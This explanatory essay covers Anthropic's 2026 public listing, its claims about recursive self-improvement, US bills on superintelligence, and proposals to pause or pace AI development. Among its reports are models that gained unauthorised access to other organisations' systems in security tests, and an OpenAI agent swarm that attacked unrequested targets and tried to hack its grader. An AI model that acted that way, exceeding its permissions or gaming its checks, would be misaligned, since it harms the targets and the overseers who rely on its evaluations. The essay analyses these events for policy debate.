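Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. After a close reading, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, was much less definite. It called recursive self-improvement "not inevitable" and placed "Closing the loop" at the end of a timeline, dated "20XX?". The two documents do not contradict each other, because a company can depend on something that may never happen. But the essay presents recursive self-improvement as something society should prepare for, whereas in Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus it is something Anthropic needs to bring about.

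A week later the company added a warning that is hard to reconcile with that plan. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic does not expect to be able to let Claude design and build its successors safely without meaningful human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. RSI in the strict sense means an AI designing and building its successors without such supervision. Anthropic could resolve the tension by automating most of the work and keeping people in charge, but a rival that removed the people might then move faster. The company told investors it was considering changes to its safety policy to keep humans in control.

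In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that some people inside the company share this concern. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) notes that Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down both the danger and what it would give up for safety. The wording matters because a sentence about risks that "AI" poses leaves out who is building it.

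Anthropic is more concrete about how its own research could go wrong. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, quotes its warning that a flaw in current models could spread into the models they help to build, "compounding across successive versions of Claude". According to Nolan, the company also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

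Mills puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Length is a poor measure of candour because company lawyers have good reason to list everything that might go wrong.

### How one warning changed in two weeks

Anthropic rewrote its warning about the speed of its research twice before the shares went on sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the versions. In October the company said it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. It also said it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", roughly a doubling of its earlier pace. On 10 November it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

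Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. In a safety document published a day earlier, the company had said that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy counts doublings the company expects as well as those it has measured. Zinner considers this rule reasonable because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waited for the scores would act too late.

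Hunt's article calls this the "RSI threshold", a term that is easy to misunderstand. Anthropic's policy has a separate test, closer to the strict sense of RSI, for whether a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic said Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to meeting that test. It told investors it had reached a version of RSI in the loose sense, in which research speeds up but people are still involved.

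Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing was public, but its readers were mostly investors, their advisers and journalists. In it, Anthropic states its conclusion but does not specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

### The filing and the essay

The order of events in June made some commentators suspicious. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1, and on June 4 it published its essay on recursive self-improvement, which called for the option of a pause.

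| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early May | Jack Clark forecasts a 60% chance of strict RSI by the end of 2028 |
| 1 June | Anthropic submits a confidential draft prospectus |
| 4 June | Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself* |
| 26 October | Anthropic files the prospectus publicly |
| 2 November | First amendment: the company "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment of Anthropic's research |
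| 10 November | Second amendment: the company has met the threshold |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

*Anthropic's statements about self-improvement and its share sale*

The dates show that Anthropic knew future shareholders might read the essay, but not that it wrote the essay for them. Both documents must have taken longer than three days to prepare, and Clark's forecast, which Axios reported on 7 May, came before the draft. But the company could already have been planning its listing in May, so a commercial motive remains possible. In any case, it had been making a similar argument to investors for years. In a fundraising document that TechCrunch reported on in 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

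The essay cannot have raised the price of Anthropic's previous funding round, because the company had raised that $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion, a few weeks before the draft, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on the sequence. By the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. But its quarterly revenue had also grown by almost half since the spring, so the rise is not evidence that the essay worked as an advertisement.

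American law also limits publicity before a share sale. When Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft, it cited Rule 135, which lets a company disclose a few basic facts about a planned offering without this counting as an offer to sell. If a company uses other publicity to stir up demand, the SEC may delay the sale. In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's listing, and Google had to include the text in its prospectus. The essay on RSI did not mention buying shares, but publishing it then carried some legal risk as well as a possible benefit.

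*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggested asking whether the company's governance would let it slow down, which is a better test than the dates. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to block or demand a pause. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, which fits the June essay's condition that other leading developers slow down too.

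### What the law asks of such claims

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement contains a false or misleading statement of a material fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. An unlikely event can therefore be material if its effects would be large enough, and people predict extremely large effects from an intelligence explosion.

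The company also has to list the main risks of the investment. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) attributes the warning about humanity to this duty. The duty probably explains part of it, but the law does not dictate the wording, and Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years. A company is more likely to be sued for leaving out a risk than for exaggerating one. A risk factor is therefore weaker evidence of what the company believes than a statement about its plans, such as the claim that it needs to close the loop.

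A warning can be misleading if it describes something as only a possibility when it has already happened. A federal appeals court applied this principle to Alphabet in 2021 and to Facebook in 2023, in cases about breaches and misuse of users' data. Anthropic said in October that it might miss an acceleration, then changed the statement in November to say that it had missed one before. The principle would explain this change, although the company has not given its reasons.

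Courts treat vague optimism differently from claims that can be checked. If a chief executive says that AI will transform the world, a shareholder who loses money usually can't sue over it, because courts assume that reasonable investors don't rely on such talk. Anthropic's figure for the share of its code that Claude writes, by contrast, can be checked against the company's records. In 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud, alleging that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

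This gives companies a reason to prefer loosely defined terms such as AGI, because a promise of a particular score by a particular date would be easier to disprove. Anthropic's threshold falls between the two because the policy defines it fairly precisely, but the evidence is mostly confidential and deciding whether the threshold has been met depends on a forecast.

American law gives forecasts less protection in an initial public offering than after a company is listed, because a 1995 statute that shields many forward-looking statements by listed companies excludes such offerings. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, even an honest opinion in a registration statement can be misleading if the company omits facts that undermine it. If Anthropic's internal estimates in November had contradicted its claim about the threshold, for example, it could not have escaped liability just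 by calling the threshold a matter of judgement. The SEC does not check whether such a claim is correct before a sale, and the front of the prospectus states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

### How a small chance supports a large price

The prospect of RSI can affect a company's value even if most investors think it unlikely. Suppose Anthropic will either succeed in some extraordinary way or have an ordinary future as a large software company, worth $0.8 trillion today. The second figure is invented. If p is the probability of success and V is what success would be worth today, in trillions of dollars, a price of $1.75 trillion is fair when

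p × V + (1 − p) × 0.8 = 1.75

With a 5% chance of success, the ordinary outcome contributes 0.95 × $0.8 trillion, or $0.76 trillion. The other $0.99 trillion has to come from success, which must therefore be worth $0.99 trillion / 0.05, or $19.8 trillion.

| Chance of success | What success must be worth |
|---|---|
| 1% | $95.8 trillion |
| 5% | $19.8 trillion |
| 10% | $10.3 trillion |
| 20% | $5.6 trillion |

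*The outcome needed to justify a $1.75 trillion price if the ordinary outcome is worth $0.8 trillion*

A 1% chance would require a prize equal to most of a year's output of the world economy. People who expect AI to do nearly all work do not find that absurd for a single company. The argument is weak because it can justify any price, since a speaker can always describe a bigger prize. It supports a valuation only if there is some evidence for the probability and shareholders would receive the money. Close competitors could drive down the profits, or a government could take the company over, which Nolan lists among the political risks in the prospectus.

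A price that depends on a small chance is also unstable. If investors lowered their estimate of the chance of a $19.8 trillion success from 5% to 2.5%, the fair price would fall 27%, from $1.75 trillion to about $1.28 trillion, even if the company's current sales stayed the same.

The same arithmetic shows how little the price of a share reflects a catastrophe. If there is a 5% chance that AI destroys the company along with everything else, and the probability of the ordinary outcome falls to 90%, success has to be worth $20.6 trillion instead of $19.8 trillion. A 5% chance of bankruptcy would have the same effect, because shareholders cannot lose more than they paid for their shares. Everyone else would bear the rest of the harm. For this reason, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues for a second prospectus that would tell the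 public about the risks to them.

### The case from revenue alone

An investor can reach a similar valuation without believing in recursive self-improvement. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic took in about $17.0 billion between July and September, compared with $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. At the latest quarter's rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion. The market valued the company at about 26 times that figure, which is expensive for a mature business.

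An investor could justify a $1.75 trillion valuation for Anthropic with assumptions about selling software, without needing a chance of a $20 trillion success. If Anthropic eventually kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, and investors then valued it at 25 times its annual profit, it would need $70 billion in profit from $280 billion in revenue, about four times the current rate. Revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third. If it grew by that much every quarter, it would pass $280 billion a year within twelve months. If it grew by that much every year, it would take about four years. Investors want a return while they wait, so the company would have to do somewhat better than this.

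Costs are the main objection to this case. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation scheme. It has also signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the current rate, though Rijo notes that the payments are spread over roughly two decades. Mills points out that customers can cut their use fairly quickly, while some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand.

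Investors did not have to say which case had persuaded them to buy the shares, so the share price is weak evidence that they believe in recursive self-improvement, even though the prospectus puts it at the centre of the company's plans.

### Start-ups and OpenAI

Several start-ups with no sales to show investors have raised money on plans that resemble that of UberTool, the self-improving company Robin Hanson imagined in 2008.

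Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's start-up, says superintelligence will be its first product. It reportedly raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, with Alphabet and Nvidia among its backers. Ricursive Intelligence uses AI to design the chips that run AI, and hopes that each will speed up the other. It raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion, in a round led by the venture firm Lightspeed. Recursive Superintelligence, whose founders include the AI researcher Richard Socher, is named after its goal of self-improvement. It reportedly raised at least $500 million in the spring of 2026, also at a valuation of about $4 billion, from investors including Google's venture arm and Nvidia.

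If Safe Superintelligence had a 1% chance of success and would otherwise be worth nothing, success would have to be worth $3.2 trillion to justify its $32 billion valuation. But investors could recover some money even if it failed, because large companies pay a lot for small teams of good researchers, as Google did for DeepMind. Nvidia has another reason to invest, since AI start-ups spend much of their money on its chips.

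OpenAI has combined the two kinds of argument. In an October 2025 broadcast, Sam Altman set a date for an automated AI researcher and put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion. When people asked how OpenAI could pay, he gave a mostly commercial answer the next week, predicting annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with Amazon promising $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. By June, according to the Miami Herald, it was preparing to file confidentially for its own stock market listing.

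### The fall in AI shares

Anthropic sold its shares in a falling market. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, what it would earn, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

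On the day of the sell-off, METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast. The news did not prevent the fall, although one day's trading is too noisy to show that investors ignored it. The reported worries were about debt, returns and construction, which matter whether or not AI ever builds its own successor. They matter more if RSI requires several more years of spending, because a company has to stay solvent until then.

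Two weeks later Anthropic nevertheless completed the largest initial public offering on record. Direct Message News reports that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each and that the price closed at $97.17 on the first day. The shares fell below $83 within a week, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune, but by 4 December they were about 45% above that price. The company's value had risen from less than $1.5 trillion to nearly $2.2 trillion in about two weeks. Its sales cannot have changed nearly that much, so most of the rise came from changes in investors' views of the future and of what other investors would pay.

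## Bills and slowdown proposals about superintelligence and self-improvement, 2025–2026

A law that bans or licenses self-improving AI has to define its terms more exactly than a company does when it tells investors that it hopes to "close the loop", because developers need to know whether they are breaking the law. Between September 2025 and October 2026, members of Congress and Anthropic drafted or outlined four federal laws on the most powerful AI systems, none of which Congress has passed.

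### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has three characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
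2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It potentially has the capacity to modify or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control and pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

A system that only matched people at most tasks would meet the second condition, though most writers would call it AGI rather than superintelligence. The senators' third condition makes danger part of the definition, whereas Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman had made safety part of his definition of "humanist superintelligence". An AI that outperformed every living scientist but could not alter itself would not count as superintelligence under the bill.

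A developer's duties begin when it takes steps to train a system with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California uses. The developer must then take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. A developer that refuses may not release the system and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. Only the department's tasks concern superintelligence. Officials would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach it, and would propose ways of preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization".

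A vague definition does less harm there than in a ban, since nobody would be fined for building superintelligence. The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is even looser. It covers any case in which an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that answered in English when asked for French would qualify. The department would collect data on how likely such incidents are, and trivial cases could obscure the serious ones.

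Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objects that although the bill gives the department no power to regulate AI, its compulsory disclosure and fines amount to "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one. The senators did intend the bill to lead to something similar, since it would require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to the commerce committee on the day it was introduced.

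### The FRONTIER Act

The main House bill began as a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft ran to 269 pages and also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it, and describes a three-year ban on state rules for developing AI models.

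In July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later rounds of training. Duties increase with the developer's size:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
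- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire a licensed outside body to assess its safeguards continuously.

The outside body would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewing a final order would require a new finding. The developer could demand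 a quick hearing and then go to court.

The bill deals with things that might go wrong as a result of superintelligence or self-improvement, such as a model evading its developer's control or deceiving the developer to get round monitoring, but its summary mentions neither term. Applying the bill would therefore not require anyone to decide whether recursive self-improvement had begun. But a laboratory could hand over all of its research to AI without taking on any extra duty, if its plan covered internal use and no catastrophe was imminent.

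Because the revenue tests don't capture companies that sell nothing, Safe Superintelligence, which says its first product will be superintelligence, could spend billions and cross the compute threshold but still have only the lightest duties. The emergency orders would apply to it, however. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even as better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability.

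The sponsors present the size tests as a strength. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the tests would let smaller firms build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". Another sponsor, the California Democrat Scott Peters, said in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill would replace "a fifty-state patchwork". It would bar states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, overriding much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July and lists no action since.

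### Khanna's ban on self-improving AI

In September 2026, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a far stricter measure, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban recursively self-improving models, as well as models that can rewrite their basic goals or their containment and shutdown systems without human involvement. It would allow such models only once federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved them. Stan (2026) describes the plan in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, based on a summary Khanna gave to CNBC.

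The agency would license the training and release of frontier models, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to it. Employees who disabled a kill switch or knowingly released an unauthorised system could face criminal charges. Companies would need extensive liability insurance, which may be hard to get, given that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

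Khanna said he had based the bill on talks with safety organisations, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and not on what AI executives wanted. The institute was formerly the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found. Stan's account of the summary does not define recursive self-improvement. At the time of the announcement, Khanna had not yet introduced the bill.

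### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a model could be blocked only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

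These figures resemble those in the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that Obernolte and Trahan would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would make the Commerce Department persuade a federal court before stopping one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that no other agency or official could suspend a model under Anthropic's draft.

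*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out the critics' case. Under the draft bill, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The instruction favours the developer, although a judge would already have heard evidence of a risk to more than 50 people by then and would be unlikely to overlook the danger.

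Critics also disliked the rules for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would override state laws, any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. Hashim found this indefensible from a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, thinks full RSI might arrive next year, though he also thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

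*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino promised to rewrite the section on preemption so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut a model down. He said the risk thresholds came from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He defended the principle behind the rules on blocking models. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard it against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it.

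Mowshowitz accepts that officials might abuse such a power, or threaten to. He thinks Cimino's comparison with workplace safety fails because a factory's mistakes are rarely permanent, while a loss of control over AI might be. He thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue later. He says it has already done this to Anthropic's Fable 5, informally and badly, and he sees that as a reason to have a formal procedure.

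Cimino also said that Anthropic's ideas about slowing AI development were too new for the company to know whether they could become law. The draft therefore left out the proposal that had brought Dario Amodei the most attention that autumn.

### Three test cases

Specific cases make the differences between these texts easier to see. In one, which roughly describes Anthropic today, a coding agent writes most of a laboratory's code while engineers choose the projects and review the results.

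In another laboratory, a program searches for better training settings. It trains 200 small models with different settings, such as how large a correction to make after each mistake. It keeps the best few settings and tries new ones close to them. The laboratory uses the winning settings for its large model. Engineers have run searches like this since long before ChatGPT. The process improves AI automatically and repeatedly, so a careless definition of recursive self-improvement would include it, although hardly anyone considers it dangerous.

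In a third laboratory, a model designs and trains its successor. A person must approve the plan before training starts and the finished model before anyone uses it.

| Text | Coding agent | Search for settings | Successor with human sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Covered if trained above 10^26 operations | Not covered | Covered if either model is above 10^26 |
| FRONTIER Act | Covered if trained above 10^26 operations | Not covered | Covered if either model is above 10^26 |
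| Khanna's summary | Banned only if RSI has its loose sense | Probably not banned | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators check it if it is a frontier model | Probably not covered | Evaluators check it, and a court can block it only if catastrophe is imminent |

*How the four texts would treat three kinds of AI-assisted AI development*

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act are clear because how they apply doesn't depend on what the AI is doing, so a coding agent and a customer-service chatbot built on the same model have the same status. Neither bill covers the search, and even the computation used in it would probably not count. Suppose the search trials used 10^25 operations and the final training run used 9.5 × 10^25. The total would be above the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but the Act counts only the training run and later changes to the model, so the model would fall just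 below it.

Khanna's proposal is the only one of the four that would forbid self-improvement itself, and what it would prohibit depends on how the term is defined. Under the loose definition, every leading laboratory would already be breaking the law. Under Anthropic's strict definition, a system that designs and develops its successor "fully autonomously", human approval might be enough to make the third laboratory legal. The laboratory could then comply by having someone approve plans as a formality. An engineer with one afternoon to review a plan that took an AI system thousands of hours to produce could not make an informed decision to reject it.

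A workable ban would therefore have to specify what the reviewer must understand, how long the review must last and what happens after a refusal, or else restrict what a laboratory uses its newest model for. Amodei later took the second approach.

The Hawley–Blumenthal definition of superintelligence might fit the third laboratory's model because it refers to a capacity to modify itself independently, which a model may have even if its owner requires signed approval. But building a successor is arguably different from enhancing one's "own functions". Under the bill, the answer would affect what officials told Congress but not what the laboratory had to do.

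### The conditions for a pause

Campaigners had asked for more than disclosure well before Khanna. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

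The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The 2025 statement set no end date and based its limit on an ability that no system yet had. It would stop a training run only if someone could predict that the run might produce superintelligence. Its scientific condition is also hard to meet, since researchers can learn only so much about the safety of a system that doesn't exist. Supporters can answer that aircraft designers and nuclear engineers must make a safety case before operating anything, and that a developer who can't make one should not proceed.

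In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did the same. It wrote that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Verifying a pause would be difficult. Anthropic pointed out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that its inputs have many other uses, and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have verified arms treaties before, but the institutions and trust took decades to build. One laboratory could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would do little except change who led. Its offer therefore did not commit it to pausing until a verification system existed, though it also promised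 to do research towards one.

### From pausing to pacing

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked for something milder that could start sooner. By "pacing" Amodei meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. He had thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He compared studying the risks of those weak models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from current models.

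Two things had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, which he called recursive self-improvement in the loose sense. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

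His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second may need government help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

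Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself and would rather have governments change the incentives through regulation. The plan does give governments a role, but the companies and the evaluators they choose would take the early steps.

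### A speed limit of 14 days

Amodei (2026) became more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve the next one. According to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026), Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14.

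Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) put the delay in her headline, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that he could hardly find words for how inadequate the 14 days were. He had earlier compared Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, and he now thought slowing to 85 was a more accurate comparison. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that recursive self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

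Even that figure is too high, because research continues during the wait with the previous model. If a new model makes research g times faster, a wait of W days costs

delay = W × (1 − 1/g)

When g is 1.25, the work done in those 14 days would have taken 11.2 days with the new model, so the company loses 2.8 days. It would lose 18 days in a 90-day wait. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the company loses 7 days in the 14-day wait and 45 days in the 90-day wait.

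Developers lose little by waiting while progress is gradual, but they lose more as each model's advantage over the last one grows. The wait would be most effective against an intelligence explosion, because later doublings of ability would otherwise take almost no time. If every model has to wait 60 days before it can help build its successor, ten generations take at least 600 days and twenty take at least 1,200, however capable the models become. With a 14-day wait, twenty generations could pass in as few as 280 days.

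The voluntary rule also handles the three test cases fairly sensibly. During the wait, Anthropic could not use a new model to write training code or train a successor, with or without a signature, but could still use it to write billing software. A search for better settings would be unaffected unless the new model ran it. The rule's weak point is the phrase "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", because safety research often also improves capabilities. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as work on getting AI to do what people want, and it helped turn language models into products.

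Amodei still opposes a full stop, writing that pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". In June, his company had said it would be good for the world to have the option to pause. The two positions are compatible if the option is for emergencies, but Amodei's later statement makes a pause sound much less likely.

### Perplexity as a limit

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made their own proposal. The Next Web reports that they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The limits would change over time, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring them by perplexity.

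Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each piece that could come next. If the pieces that really come next had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

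Limiting models by perplexity has advantages over counting operations. When someone finds a better algorithm, a model's perplexity falls even if its training compute stays the same, so a perplexity limit would not go out of date as a limit of 10^26 operations does. Perplexity also takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly, whereas an exam stops distinguishing between models once they reach full marks.

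Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He had led the 2020 research showing that prediction error, which perplexity measures, falls steadily as developers add data, parameters and computation. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

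Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text, and may even make it worse at that. A laboratory at the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning. That would be an odd result for a safety rule, because reinforcement learning is also how models learn to exploit whatever is grading them, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in the incident that alarmed Amodei.

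A limit would also give companies a reason to game the measure by making their models look worse, whereas they normally want to look good on a benchmark. Perplexity also depends on how a model divides up text. A model that gives a whole passage a probability of 1/2^3000 has a perplexity of 8 if it splits the passage into 1,000 pieces and 4 if it splits it into 1,500. A regulator could solve this by measuring every model per character on the same secret texts, but that would not help with reinforcement learning.

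Human ability is also an awkward reference point, because Redwood Research found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next piece of text than even fairly small language models, although those models could not have done an office job. Perplexity could still be useful for pacing if laboratories used it to compare successive models and added tests of what the models can do on their own.

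### Arguments against slowing down

Amodei himself gave two of the main arguments against slowing down. One is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, an objection that depends on how real the race with China is. The other is that slower progress delays the benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right, even one year of delay would mean a great many preventable deaths. A supporter of slowing down has to argue that the year reduces the risk of something worse, which is why Amodei spends so much of his September essay on how researchers would use the time.

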